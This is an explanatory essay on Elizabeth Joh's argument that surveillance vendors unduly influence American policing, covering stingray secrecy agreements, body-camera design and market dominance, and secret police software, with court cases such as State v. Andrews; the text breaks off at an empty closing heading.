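# Elizabeth Joh on the undue influence of surveillance technology companies on policing

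## What did Joh argue, and what makes a vendor's influence "undue"?

Elizabeth Joh is a professor of law at the University of California, Davis, who writes about how technology changes police work. Her faculty page, UC Davis School of Law's *Elizabeth E. Joh*, lists early articles on private policing and then a long run of work on DNA databases, predictive software, body cameras and police robots. In September 2017 the online edition of the New York University Law Review published her essay on the companies that sell surveillance tools to American police. (It starts at page 19 of volume 92. Some later citations, including the one on her faculty page, give page 101.)

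In *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing*, Joh argued that police departments often do not control the surveillance technology they use. Vendors, the private companies that sell, license or lease it to them, continue to shape police work long after the sale. She based her argument on three products: stingrays, body cameras and "big data" software. A stingray, or cell-site simulator, imitates a cellphone tower so that nearby phones reveal their identity or location. Big data software searches large data sets for people and places that may deserve police attention.

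Police departments were buying a lot of this equipment at the time, partly because their critics asked for it. Joh (2018), in *Police Surveillance Machines*, dates a dramatic rise in demand to 2015, after several widely shared incidents of police violence. The family of Michael Brown, the teenager whom an officer shot dead in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, was among those asking for it. They wanted recordings that the public could review.

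### What earlier scholars had left out

Legal scholars already knew that outside money changes local policing, but the money they studied was federal. In *Federal Programs and the Real Costs of Policing*, Rachel Harmon (2015) examined the dozens of federal statutes that let agencies give money and power to local police. Policing intrudes on people's autonomy, privacy and property, and no budget records these harms. Local officials ordinarily have a reason to limit them, because residents get angry at officials when the harm becomes too great. Harmon argued that federal programs weaken this check. They make policing look cheaper to a town than it is, and some pay the police department directly, bypassing the city government, which makes it less clear who is responsible.

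Catherine Crump (2016), in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, narrowed the question to surveillance equipment, with case studies of Seattle, Oakland and San Diego. Seattle's council had approved police drones without realising it. One member, Nick Licata, recalled seeing drones on a committee table, asking where they came from, and being told that the council had approved them two years earlier. Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a centre that would link all the city's surveillance systems. Large federal grants helped fund such purchases. The State Homeland Security Program alone awarded $9.9 billion between 2003 and 2014, though that sum also paid for planning, training and other equipment, and Crump notes that few programs record how much goes to surveillance.

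Joh cites both scholars and says that the role of vendors, by contrast, had gone "largely unnoticed". Some scholars had noticed it, and in her footnotes she cites a 2014 article by Stephanie Pell and Christopher Soghoian on the stingray and a 2017 manuscript by Rebecca Wexler on trade secrets in criminal cases. Joh's contribution was to treat three seemingly unrelated products as cases of one problem.

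This problem would also remain if city councils reviewed purchases carefully, which is the obvious fix for the one Crump describes. A council could read every document, debate the purchase for a month and vote yes, and still buy a product whose workings the vendor will not show to anyone at the city.

### The definition

Joh defines undue influence as the commercial self-interest of a surveillance vendor when it "overrides principles of accountability and transparency normally governing the police". She added this definition after her February 2017 draft, which has the same three products and the same three harms but uses the term without defining it.

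Two conditions have to hold. A vendor's commercial interest must be at work, and police accountability or transparency must give way to it. A company that makes money selling radios to the police meets only the condition about commercial interest. A police chief who hides a program out of embarrassment has damaged transparency, but for reasons that have nothing to do with a vendor. (Taken literally, the definition says that an influence is a kind of interest, which can't be quite right. Her cases make the meaning clear enough: it is the influence that vendors exert when they pursue that interest.)

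Under this definition, influence can be undue even if nobody breaks the law or means harm. Undue influence therefore differs from bribery, in which an official betrays a duty in return for a private benefit. It also differs from lobbying, in which a company tries to persuade officials who remain free to refuse. Joh does describe some hard selling, such as emails in which the body-camera company Taser urged police officials to skip competitive bidding. But most of the influence she has in mind comes from the product and its contract, and it continues even when the company isn't trying to persuade anyone.

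Joh uses "undue influence" differently from contract law and the law of wills, where it means that one person's pressure overcomes another's free choice. A department could willingly sign a vendor's terms, and the vendor's influence could still be undue by Joh's definition.

Joh calls it unremarkable that the police, like any complex organisation, depend on outside companies for everything from uniforms to bulletproof vests. She is more concerned when a product is central to forming suspicion, meaning the grounds on which officers single out a person or a place.

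### The argument step by step

Her reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Police departments buy surveillance tools that they do not make.
2. Some of these tools help to generate the suspicion behind stops, frisks and arrests.
3. Vendors keep some control over the tools after the sale.
4. Constitutional limits and public records laws bind the police but not the vendors.
5. So oversight aimed only at the police misses decisions that matter.

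Joh's argument depends mostly on vendors' continuing control. If a vendor's influence ended at delivery, the department would be responsible for every later choice, and existing oversight could cover those choices. Joh therefore spends much of the essay on what happens after the purchase. Departments remain bound by the secrecy terms in their contracts. Many store their body-camera video with the company that sold them the cameras. When New York's police cancelled a contract with the data-analysis company Palantir in 2017, the company handed over its past analysis without the key needed to translate it for a new system.

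The premise about legal limits starts from how Americans usually regulate police technology, which is by regulating the police. The Supreme Court has ruled on surveillance aircraft, thermal imagers and GPS trackers. Congress and the state legislatures have set standards for electronic eavesdropping, and cities control police budgets. Joh says the constitutional limits on the police do not regulate vendors, which also have little obligation to give the public access.

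Joh overstates slightly when she writes, later in the essay, that records-request laws do not reach these companies. A vendor's contract becomes, in effect, a public record once a police department holds a copy, and Joh herself reports that journalists and civil liberties groups obtained stingray agreements this way. The laws do not reach material the vendor never hands over, such as source code.

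Joh's modest conclusion is that any plan for police accountability is incomplete if it ignores vendors. She does not conclude that companies run police departments, or that the police are their victims. Her conclusion is much easier to defend than her claim near the end of the essay that police departments are "often at the mercy of" the companies.

### Searches, warrants and trade secrets

The harms Joh describes depend partly on what counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Courts do not treat every act of looking as a search, so an officer can watch a street corner without conducting one. The government conducts a search when it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy, a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), or when it intrudes on property to obtain information.

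Joh relies on two cases about when police use of technology counts as a search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for heat that might indicate marijuana growing inside. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because, without the device, police would have had to enter the home to learn the same thing. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the government attached a GPS receiver to a car without a valid warrant and collected 28 days of location data. The majority held that physically installing the receiver was a search. Five justices, in separate opinions, indicated that tracking someone for that long would intrude on privacy even if no one touched the car.

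If something counts as a search, the police generally need a warrant from a judge. To get one, they must show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A pen register order is far easier to get. A pen register was originally a device that recorded the numbers dialled from a telephone, according to Joh's draft, and the term now covers devices with similar functions. To get an order, the police need only show that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing investigation. Under the federal statute, the court "shall" then grant it.

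So what the police tell the judge matters a great deal. In some stingray cases, they applied for a pen register order without mentioning the stingray.

The law on what counts as a search has changed since 2017, when the Supreme Court had just agreed to hear *Carpenter v. United States*. The Court decided in 2018 that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court reached the same result for a much shorter stretch of location data, which police had obtained from Google after a credit union robbery. Lower courts now disagree about licence-plate cameras from the vendor Flock. According to Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), one federal court held that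 looking up a car's past locations was a search that required a warrant, and another court held that it was not. Courts can consider these questions only when someone in the case knows what technology the police used.

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential and the law protects. Unlike a patent holder, the owner of a trade secret never has to publish it. Companies usually rely on trade secrets to keep rivals from copying their products, but a vendor will often also refuse to explain its software to a defendant, who may want to know why the software flagged him.

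### Three products and three harms

Joh pairs each product with one harm.

| Product | Where the vendor's influence comes from | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stingrays | Nondisclosure agreements, in which police promise to keep information about the product secret | Distorted Fourth Amendment law: judges cannot rule on a method they have never heard of |
| Body cameras | One company's dominance of the market, which gives its design choices wide effect | Accountability fixed by design: the camera's features help settle what gets recorded |
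| Big data software | Trade secret claims | Outsourced suspicion: software flags a person or place, and outsiders cannot check why |

These harms fall on different people. When secrecy keeps judges from ruling on stingrays, everyone waits years for a legal rule they need, including people whom no stingray ever tracked. A badly designed camera hurts whoever needs the missing footage, who may be the officer. A wrong threat score hurts the person it was given to, since an officer may draw a gun because of a number that nobody at the scene can explain.

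Body cameras also differ from the other cases because the problem with their design doesn't depend on secrecy. A department can read the specifications before it buys. Accountability may suffer even when there is full transparency about the product, and a definition of undue influence that mentioned only transparency would have missed this.

In 2017, Joh had limited evidence for the software harm and relied partly on a prediction. Her main courtroom example is TrueAllele, a program that helps match suspects to mixed DNA samples, which she concedes is not a tool for developing suspicion. Courts had let its maker withhold the source code, and she predicted that the same pattern would "likely repeat itself" with software that does generate suspicion.

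### Does the definition cover too much?

Every supplier follows its own interest, and every product limits what its buyer can do. A carmaker, for example, determines how fast a patrol car can go. If that counts as undue influence, the term applies to every company that sells to the police.

Joh's text suggests that a vendor's influence is undue only if its self-interest overrides something the police should and otherwise would do. A nondisclosure agreement can stop an officer from telling a court how he found a suspect, whereas a carmaker's wish for profit does not stop him from telling a court how fast the car was going. In her introduction, Joh describes contracts that block information which the police "are supposed to and otherwise would disclose". This can be used to test whether, without the vendor's terms, the police would have had a duty to disclose the information and would have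 done so.

Joh's remark about suspicion is better read as describing something that makes undue influence worse than as part of the definition. If the definition covered only tools that help pick out suspects, it would exclude one of her own examples, the ordinary body camera, which records an encounter but does not help police choose whom to stop, though adding facial recognition would change this. And if a vest maker required departments to keep quiet about vests that had failed, both conditions would hold and "undue" would seem like the right word, even though no suspicion was involved.

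It is harder to explain why a vendor's influence through product design is undue. Asking what the police would otherwise have disclosed doesn't help with a camera that saves no sound from the seconds before an officer presses record. The essay's best explanation is that elected bodies and the police answerable to them are supposed to make policing policy, but a dominant vendor's design becomes the policy when they are slow to act. Joh's later work emphasizes this argument more. In *The Harms of Police Surveillance Technology Monopolies* (2021), Joh and Thomas Joo write of a hidden and undue influence on "an important democratic function".

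This reading can account for the body-camera example, but it makes undue influence depend on what the city did as well as on what the vendor did. A city that debated the question and decided it did not want the sound before buying that camera would not be under undue influence, but a neighbouring city that bought the same camera without thinking about it would be.

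## How does vendor secrecy keep police methods from courts and the public?

The stingray is the best-documented case of vendor secrecy because journalists, defence lawyers and judges have made much of the paperwork public. A switched-on phone looks for the nearest cell tower about every seven seconds, even when no one is making a call. A stingray, which is about the size of a suitcase, imitates that tower, so phones in range send it their serial numbers. Police can use it to list every phone in a place or to find a phone they already know about. They would otherwise have to ask the phone company where a phone is, so a stingray lets them locate it without anyone outside the department having to know.

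### How the agreements came about

The Harris Corporation, a defence contractor in Florida, dominated the market for stingrays. It needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, to supply them to local police. In October 2010, Joh reports, Harris asked the FCC to withhold all information about the devices from the public, arguing that competitors might learn its proprietary information and criminals might learn to evade the devices. The FCC granted authorization in March 2012 on the conditions that Harris sell only to law enforcement and public safety officials, and that state and local agencies coordinate with the FBI before acquiring or using the equipment.

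Joh writes that in practice these conditions meant police had to sign nondisclosure agreements, often overseen by the FBI. But both agreements she quotes predate the authorization. Tucson signed in 2010, and Baltimore's agreement is dated July 2011. The Center for Human Rights and Privacy's *Non-Disclosure Agreements Between FBI and Local Law Enforcement for StingRay* lists six more from before March 2012. The 2012 conditions can't have caused any of these, although an earlier authorization on similar terms might have. The FCC also denied requiring police to sign an agreement with the FBI, according to MuckRock, a site that files and publishes public records requests. That contradicted the wording of an FBI agreement that police in Tacoma, Washington, had released.

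In an agreement with Harris, Tucson promised not to discuss, publish or release any information about stingrays without the company's written consent. Harris could therefore decide what the city told the public about its police's use of them.

Baltimore's agreement was with the FBI. The police department and the State's Attorney, the city's chief prosecutor, could present evidence that the Harris equipment produced, but they promised to provide no information about the equipment itself in warrant applications, pre-trial disclosure, testimony or appeals without the FBI's written approval. If a judge ordered them to disclose it, they had to alert the FBI so that it could intervene. Prosecutors also agreed to seek dismissal of a case if the FBI asked. Some departments had to weigh public records laws against agreements with both the FBI and the manufacturer, according to MuckRock's *Law enforcement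 divided over releasing StingRay docs*.

### State v. Andrews

In May 2014 Baltimore police had a warrant to arrest Kerron Andrews, whom they suspected of shooting three people during a drug purchase, but they didn't know where he was. Detective Michael Spinnato confirmed Andrews's phone number through an informant and applied for a pen register order. In the application (Baltimore Police Department, *In the Matter of an Application of the State of Maryland*, 2014), he asked to use a pen register and a "Cellular Tracking Device" without geographical limits. He certified that the police would learn Andrews's location from the numbers his phone called and the numbers that called it. He did not mention a stingray. A judge signed the order the same day.

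The phone company then supplied coordinates, accurate only to within 200 to 1,600 metres. Officers went to a group of 30 to 35 apartments, where Detective John Haley used a Hailstorm, a newer Harris model. He later explained in court that the operator enters the phone's serial number and the device shows the signal's direction, as on a clock face, and its strength. Haley followed the signal to one apartment. A woman let the officers in, and they found Andrews on the couch with the phone in his pocket. They then got a warrant to search the apartment and found a gun in the couch cushions.

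Andrews's lawyer needed about ten months to learn how the police had found him. Prosecutors left the method out of their first disclosures, in July 2014. When asked directly in January 2015, they wrote that they had no information about it. In May the prosecutor emailed that she understood the police had used a stingray. The police had apparently not told her either, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. But her office was a party to the agreement with the FBI.

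In March 2016, Maryland's Court of Special Appeals, then the state's intermediate appeals court, ruled that police need a warrant, or an order that meets the same constitutional standard, to use a stingray. The state had argued that anyone who turns on a phone "voluntarily" shares its location, as The Intercept's *Maryland Appellate Court Rebukes Police for Concealing Use of Stingrays* (2016) reported. In *State of Maryland v. Kerron Andrews*, Judge Leahy (2016) rejected this argument, holding that people reasonably expect the police not to turn their phones into real-time tracking devices, so using a stingray is a Fourth Amendment search.

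The pen register order did not meet it. The judge who signed it had written that "probable cause exists", but he meant only that the information was likely to be relevant to an investigation. He could have expected the application to produce a list of phone numbers, not, in Leahy's words, "a real-time fix on [Andrews's] location". The court suppressed the gun because the police had no reason to search that apartment except that the Hailstorm had led them there. The arrest stood because Andrews had not challenged it.

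Leahy also criticized the secrecy agreement. Judges can't decide whether a search is reasonable without knowing how the police carry it out and what it might reveal. An agreement that stops the police from explaining this, she wrote, "obstructs the court's ability to make the necessary constitutional appraisal".

Andrews then sued the police in federal court, where a trial judge decided in 2018 that the pen register order did count as a warrant for the stingray, the opposite of what the state court had held. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took up the case in 2020 (FindLaw, *Kerron Andrews v. Baltimore City Police Department*). By then the police conceded that they had searched Andrews's phone with the Hailstorm and had needed a warrant. But the judges could not decide whether the order was good enough, because they did not know the device's range, how many phones it could reach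 or what data it collected and stored. The police department's lawyer couldn't clearly explain how it worked either. Nearly six years after the arrest, the judges sent the case back to the trial court to find out. The Baltimore City Law Department's *Police Misconduct Litigation Report* (2025) still listed the suit with no outcome.

### How secrecy slows the law

Defendants who never heard about the stingray missed a lot of opportunities to challenge it. A Baltimore detective testified in 2015 that his department had used stingrays 4,300 times since 2007, and that he personally had done so 600 to 800 times in less than two years. In Tallahassee, Florida, police admitted in 2014 to at least 200 uses without a warrant and without informing the courts. (These are counts of uses. Nobody knows how many would have led to a successful challenge.)

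Prosecutors sometimes dropped charges when the defence was close to learning about the use of a stingray. In St. Louis, police investigating a series of robberies in 2013 had traced a victim's phone to a motel room, but their report referred only to a "proven law enforcement technique". Prosecutors dropped more than a dozen charges against three defendants the day before an officer was due to answer questions about the suspected stingray. They denied that the two were connected, though a detective had already refused to discuss stingray use because of a nondisclosure agreement. A fourth defendant, Wilqueda Lillard, had pleaded guilty. She withdrew her plea, arguing that nobody had told her about the stingray, and prosecutors dismissed her case too.

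In a 2014 robbery case in Baltimore, Haley gave the same reason for not answering a defence lawyer's question. Judge Barry Williams told him, "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court," and prosecutors withdrew the evidence.

Dropping a case helps the defendant but leaves everyone else without a ruling. The cases dropped are also the ones in which a judge was about to hear how the police had used a stingray.

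The delay can help the police in a later case. In July 2017 Maryland's highest court considered *State of Maryland v. Robert L. Copes, Jr*, in which Baltimore detectives had used a Hailstorm under a similar pen register order during a murder investigation in February 2014. Judge McDonald (2017), writing for a 4–3 majority, assumed that this was a search but allowed the evidence. American courts generally admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officers acted in reasonable good faith. Whether the detectives had done so depended partly on how clear it should have been to them that courts would call this a search and find the order inadequate.

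The law was not very clear in 2014, partly because Baltimore's police had by then used stingrays for seven years while telling judges almost nothing about them. The secrecy therefore helped create the uncertainty that later excused the search. The detectives had followed a procedure that the State's Attorney and the police department's lawyer had approved. That makes it easier to see the detectives' good faith, but not the good faith of the people who had agreed to the secrecy.

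Secrecy can't explain the whole delay. Courts also disagreed for years about police use of phone companies' location records, which was no secret, until the Supreme Court decided *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. In 2012, a federal court in Texas treated stingrays as tracking devices, not pen registers. In 2014, the year of Andrews's arrest, Maryland's legislature passed a law requiring probable cause for real-time phone tracking. In a note on the bill that lawmakers could read, legislative staff named the StingRay and described devices that imitate a cell tower, the kind of device police had not mentioned to the judge in Andrews's case.

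### Was Harris "most responsible"?

Joh concludes that Harris was the party "most responsible" for slowing the law down, and she has some good evidence. Harris asked the FCC for confidentiality, partly for commercial reasons, months before the earliest FBI agreement on the Center for Human Rights and Privacy's list. In Tucson, a contract gave Harris a veto over disclosure.

The FBI looks at least as responsible for this secrecy as Harris. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2014) pointed out that the FBI made local police sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could buy a stingray from Harris. Under Baltimore's agreement, the FBI, not Harris, could approve disclosure or ask prosecutors to drop a case. Even in Tucson, where the city had contracted with Harris, an FBI agent submitted a declaration when the ACLU of Arizona sued for records. He cited the FBI's own agreement and said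 disclosure would reveal sensitive law enforcement capabilities.

Other agencies wanted secrecy too. The US Marshals Service lent a stingray to police in Florida and asked them to keep quiet about it. According to an internal police email, officers were to write in their reports that they had "received information from a confidential source regarding the location of the suspect". In another Florida case, police avoided applying for a warrant because they did not want to reveal the technology. Baltimore's police had been using stingrays for four years before the 2011 agreement, so the agreement can't account for their silence during that time.

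Harris later left the local market, so we can roughly check whether the secrecy depended on the company. Journalists reported in 2020 that Harris, by then called L3Harris, would stop selling stingrays to state and local police. Departments were turning to Tactical Support Equipment, which sells devices made by a Canadian firm, Octasic. The ACLU requested the FBI's more recent agreements in 2021, sued to get them, and received records in 2022 and 2023. In the records from after 2018, it found nothing to suggest that the FBI still required nondisclosure agreements from police who bought their own devices, but the FBI did still require them from police who used the FBI's devices.

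A vendor's wish to protect its sales is a poor explanation for the agreements on borrowed devices, because the borrowing agency isn't buying anything. It is less clear why the purchase agreements seem to have stopped. Harris's departure may have contributed, but by then courts and newspapers had also described the devices in detail.

The FBI's terms from May 2020 show how police can keep their use of a stingray out of court without anyone dropping a case. Police could use what they learned only as a lead, not as primary evidence in affidavits, hearings or trials. They also had to confirm the suspect's location by an independent method that a court would accept. A defendant would then see the evidence from that method and might never learn that police had used a stingray. The FBI added that it would use "all appropriate legal means" to limit testimony about the technology in state and local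 proceedings.

In *Docs Show FBI Pressures Cops to Keep Phone Surveillance Secrets*, the privacy blogger Dissent (2023) quotes Dell Cameron of Wired, who reported that police would still routinely agree to drop charges if necessary. Baltimore's 2011 agreement included such a promise, but the 2020 terms that the ACLU quotes do not.

On this evidence, "most responsible" probably describes the FBI better than Harris. Tucson is a clear case of undue influence in Joh's sense, because a vendor's contract kept the city from being open. Baltimore is more mixed, because a vendor and a federal agency both wanted secrecy, for partly different reasons. Defendants were harmed in the same way in both cities, but a law that regulated only vendors would have left Baltimore's agreement in place.

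The rules on warrants have become stricter. Since September 2015 the Justice Department has required its agents to get a warrant before using a stingray, except in emergencies, and to tell the judge which technology they plan to use. The policy also applies when they help local police. By 2017, California, Virginia, Minnesota, Washington and Utah had passed warrant laws too. In *Carpenter* the Supreme Court dealt with past location records and expressly left real-time tracking open, so it did not settle whether police need a warrant to use a stingray. Even when police get a warrant and the judge knows about the stingray, the defendant may not. The defence may see only the independent evidence that the FBI told police to collect.

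### Software that nobody outside can check

Police often kept their use of stingrays secret. People may know that a department uses the software in Joh's third example, but the vendor won't explain how the software reaches its results.

PredPol used a secret algorithm to mark 500-foot squares on a city map where it predicted crime. (The company later renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023.) Joh is concerned that arrests partly reflect where officers choose to patrol. A program that relied heavily on past arrests could send officers back to the same streets, where more arrests would seem to confirm the prediction. Outsiders can't tell whether this is happening unless they know what data the program uses and how heavily it weights each kind.

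Intrado's Beware software searched property records, commercial databases, recent purchases and social media posts, and within seconds gave officers a threat score for someone they were about to meet. Joh says that even the police did not know how the software calculated the score, because Intrado treated its algorithm as a trade secret. A report she cites in a footnote does say, though, that local departments set standards for what information was relevant.

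A score like this can contribute to an arrest without appearing in court. An officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to arrest them. Courts let informants' tips count towards both, and Joh expects courts to treat software the same way. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor she cites, argued in 2012 that a prediction could justify a stop, but only with some corroboration.

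To see what Joh means by outsourced suspicion, suppose an officer answers a call and sees a high threat score for the man at the address. The man puts a hand in his pocket. The officer might have ignored this in anyone else, but he now sees a threat, searches the man for weapons and finds drugs. He mentions only the hand in his report. If he does mention the score, the defence will want to know how the software produced it and how often such scores are wrong. A judge can ask how an informant knew something and whether he has been right before, but the police may be unable to answer similar questions about a secret algorithm.

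ShotSpotter was secretive about its data. Its system, which at least 90 cities were using when Joh wrote, locates gunshots to within 80 feet. ShotSpotter (now called SoundThinking) claimed to own the data, and its chief executive compared releasing it under public records laws to "taking someone else's Netflix subscription". The company offered to sell the data to its government customers, but few bought it, perhaps because police departments were unsure what they already owned.

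This claim matters because researchers can test a product without seeing its source code. For example, they could compare ShotSpotter's alerts with what officers found when they arrived, but they would need access to the alerts.

Joh cited no court rulings on secret threat scores, only rulings on the DNA program TrueAllele. In one, a Pennsylvania judge accepted in 2016 that disclosing the program's source code could "cause great harm" to the company.

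Courts have since become less deferential, at least in New Jersey. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court ordered that the defence get access to TrueAllele's source code before the trial judge decided whether the results were reliable enough to use. The court required a protective order limiting what the defence's experts may do with the code, so that they can check the program while the company keeps its secret from competitors. The same court went further in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a robbery case in which police had used facial recognition to find a suspect. It ordered the state to give the defence information about the search and the software used. This ruling is closer to Joh's concern than any ruling about DNA, because facial recognition is a tool for developing suspicion.

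Both defendants knew what to ask for. Pickett's prosecutors wanted to present the TrueAllele results at trial, so they had to reveal that they had used the program. Police don't have to mention a threat score if the officer can justify the stop by what he saw. The man with his hand in his pocket could ask for the source code under a ruling like *Pickett* only if someone told him there had been a score.

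## How do product design and market dominance shape police practice?

Somebody has to decide when a police body camera records, who can switch it on, and whether the people in front of it can tell that it is recording. Police chiefs, city councils and legislatures can all write rules about this, but the company that makes the camera usually decides first, because it has to settle many of the same questions before it can sell the product.

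### How a feature becomes a rule

Joh gives several examples. Some cameras alert the public when they are recording, while others have a "stealth mode" that lets officers record without anyone noticing. A department that hasn't decided whether to allow secret recording may end up allowing it if its cameras already have the feature. Remote activation lets a supervisor start a camera, which may preserve more footage but also annoy the officer wearing it. A buffer continuously saves the last few seconds of video while the camera is idle. When the officer presses record, the camera keeps those seconds, so the footage starts before the officer decided to film.

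These features act as policy mostly where no written policy exists. In 2016 California's legislature failed, for the second year running, to pass any major law on police body cameras. That year the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Upturn found that only six of the fifty departments they examined had policies on biometrics, such as facial recognition. Taser's chief executive, Rick Smith, was already predicting that its cameras would recognise faces. Joh expected most police departments to get this feature before they had decided whether to allow it.

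Instead, the company held back. In June 2019 Axon, as Taser had by then renamed itself, pledged to keep face matching off its body cameras. Its AI ethics board had advised that the technology was not reliable enough. Joh's prediction had failed for the time being, but her argument still applied, because a company had again made the decision for its customers. Axon accepted the advice only "at this time", so it could also change its mind for them. (California's legislature did act that year, with a three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras.)

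### The shooting of Keith Scott

In September 2016 a plain-clothes police officer without a body camera shot and killed Keith Scott in Charlotte, North Carolina. A uniformed officer who came to the scene did have a camera. Department policy required uniformed officers to switch on their cameras before any investigative contact with civilians, but he waited until about 45 seconds after he arrived, when his colleague had already shot Scott. The camera's buffer had saved the previous 30 seconds of video, but without sound, so nobody could use it to check what, if anything, the police had said to Scott before the shooting.

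If the officer had followed the policy, the camera would have recorded picture and sound throughout, and the buffer would hardly have mattered. Because he turned it on late, roughly the first 15 seconds were lost completely, and the buffer saved the next 30 seconds without sound. A camera that also buffered sound would still have missed the first 15 seconds, but it would have recorded what the police said during the next 30.

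Joh calls the failure "as much a design issue as it was human error". This seems a little generous to the officer, whose delay caused the whole gap, while the design caused only part of it. But designers can plan for officers who forget to press record or don't want to. Joh suggests a camera that starts when the patrol car's lights come on, and Taser already sold one that started when an officer switched on a stun gun. The plainclothes officer wasn't wearing a camera, a separate problem from the buffer and his colleague's delay.

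A city might reasonably prefer a silent buffer. The buffer runs while the officer isn't deliberately recording, so with sound it would pick up private conversations between calls.

The Scott case is good evidence that design affects accountability. It is much weaker evidence that one company's market position left Charlotte without a choice, because Joh doesn't name the company that made this camera or show that the city had no alternative.

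### Why most departments bought from Taser

When Joh wrote, Taser had about three-quarters of the American market for police body cameras. It had started with a big advantage because it supplied almost every department that bought stun guns. The company claimed to have relationships with 17,000 of the country's 18,000 law enforcement agencies.

Those relationships also helped Taser avoid competition. Public agencies normally have to invite competing bids, but most procurement laws let them award a sole-source contract without bidding when only one supplier is said to be suitable. A Taser representative emailed police officials in Richmond, Virginia, to point out this exception in the state's procurement guide. In December 2015 Richmond's police signed a $2.4 million no-bid contract with Taser. Taser's marketing also claimed that it had the only "full-featured" camera platform that worked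 "at scale". As Joh and her colleague Thomas Joo note in *The Harms of Police Surveillance Technology Monopolies*, nobody can test that claim without knowing what those phrases mean.

Storing video was far more profitable for Taser than selling cameras. In 2015 police in Birmingham, Alabama, bought about $180,000 worth of cameras from Taser as part of a five-year, $889,000 contract. The other roughly $709,000 paid for the rest of the package, including data storage and management.

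These figures help explain why, in April 2017, Taser offered every police department in the country free cameras, software and storage for a year. If Taser had given Birmingham its cameras for free, it would still have kept about 80% of the contract's value. The cameras also worked only with Taser's own software, so a department had to subscribe to keep using them after the free year. An executive at Safariland, whose Vievu division sold rival cameras, called the offer a "Venus flytrap". He was not neutral, but the description fits another deal that Joh and Joo found, in which Axon offered a police department $71,000 worth of free recording equipment for its interview rooms if it renewed its body-camera contract for five years.

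### Didn't the police choose?

These departments signed voluntarily, and the biggest one, New York's, chose Vievu over Taser in 2016, partly because Vievu was cheaper. Taser complained formally to the police commissioner and later offered the department 1,000 free cameras. The resulting price war also benefited other departments, since it included the free-year offer. Departments also write their own rules about when to record, and in Charlotte the camera would have captured the sound if the officer had followed the department's rule.

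Police agencies did have choices, but many felt they weren't using them well. In a 2015 survey of seventy large law enforcement agencies, a common complaint was that technology decisions were driven by vendor selection instead of the agencies' own technical requirements. This supports Joh's argument, though it also puts some of the blame on the agencies. A department that hasn't worked out what it needs will probably buy whatever a vendor offers, even in a competitive market.

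New York's choice didn't last long either. Axon bought Vievu in 2018, and acknowledged that it did so partly to get the New York contract, which it had failed to win by bidding. According to the Federal Trade Commission, which challenged the purchase, Axon then raised prices substantially and stopped developing Vievu's products. New York had been large enough to start a price war, but about half of local police departments in the United States have fewer than ten full-time officers. Axon seems unlikely to offer 1,000 free cameras to win a contract with a department that small.

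### The cost of leaving

Lock-in means a customer depends on a vendor because leaving would be costly. Joh gives the example of Palantir. New York's police had used its software since at least 2012 to find connections between people and crimes. When the department cancelled the contract in 2017, Palantir withheld the key for translating its past analysis, arguing that handing it over would compromise its intellectual property.

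New York left despite the lock-in, but the department risked losing the use of about five years of analysis. A department thinking about leaving would have to weigh that risk.

A police department that changes body camera vendors has to pay for new hardware, new software, retraining and another round of bidding. Police also have to keep footage for years in some cases, especially those involving misconduct, and Oakland's police alone were producing seven to eight terabytes a month. The department must either convert its old footage to a new format or pay the old vendor to keep viewing it. Joh and Joo add that the old vendor has no reason to help.

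Lock-in can then justify further contracts without bidding. Las Cruces, New Mexico, bought Axon cameras in 2014. When state law required its police to use more cameras, the city gave Axon another contract in 2020 on a sole-source basis, partly because it already used Axon's equipment. The council said switching would probably duplicate costs, but cited no figures. Even if the council was right, a city that reasons this way will find Axon the only suitable supplier every time the contract comes up, and will never learn what a competitor would have charged.

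### From cameras to platforms

Joh's 2017 essay treats the body camera mostly as a single product. With Joo, she extends the argument to platforms, which are integrated packages of devices, software and data storage from one vendor. Axon's package could include cameras, stun guns, drones and unlimited storage, with software to transcribe recordings and blur faces.

Axon's accounts show how quickly it moved toward subscriptions. Subscription bundles brought in 34% of its $268 million revenue in 2016, or about $91 million. By 2019 subscriptions brought in 71% of $531 million, or about $377 million, roughly four times as much. In 2020 the most expensive bundle cost $239 per officer per month for at least five years. A department with 100 officers would be committing to at least $14,340 per officer, or more than $1.4 million in total.

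Joh and Joo concede that such a department might get good value for its money. A 2018 study of Baltimore's police found separate systems that didn't share information and a records system that relied entirely on manual data entry. Products from a single vendor are more likely to work together, and a large company can maintain and secure them better than a small police department can. Commanders could also review officers' conduct more easily. If many departments used the same platform, the combined data might reveal patterns of misconduct that no single department would notice.

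They worry about what happens when one company runs the platform for most of the country. A department that has already paid for the platform has an incentive to add whatever the vendor offers next, especially at a discount. In a 2020 proposal to Walnut Creek, California, Axon cut the price of its drone service by 100%. Departments that want to share data with their neighbours also have a reason to use the same platform, unless the vendors agree on common standards.

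The vendor also gains from the data. Under Axon's contracts, the police own their data, but Axon asks them to share it to train its AI. Smith told investors in 2018 that the company had the largest data set in public safety, at more than 40 petabytes. In Covering Companies' *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025), a financial analyst said Axon had "probably the best data on public safety in the world". A new competitor couldn't copy that data, although it could copy the camera fairly easily.

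### Axon and Flock

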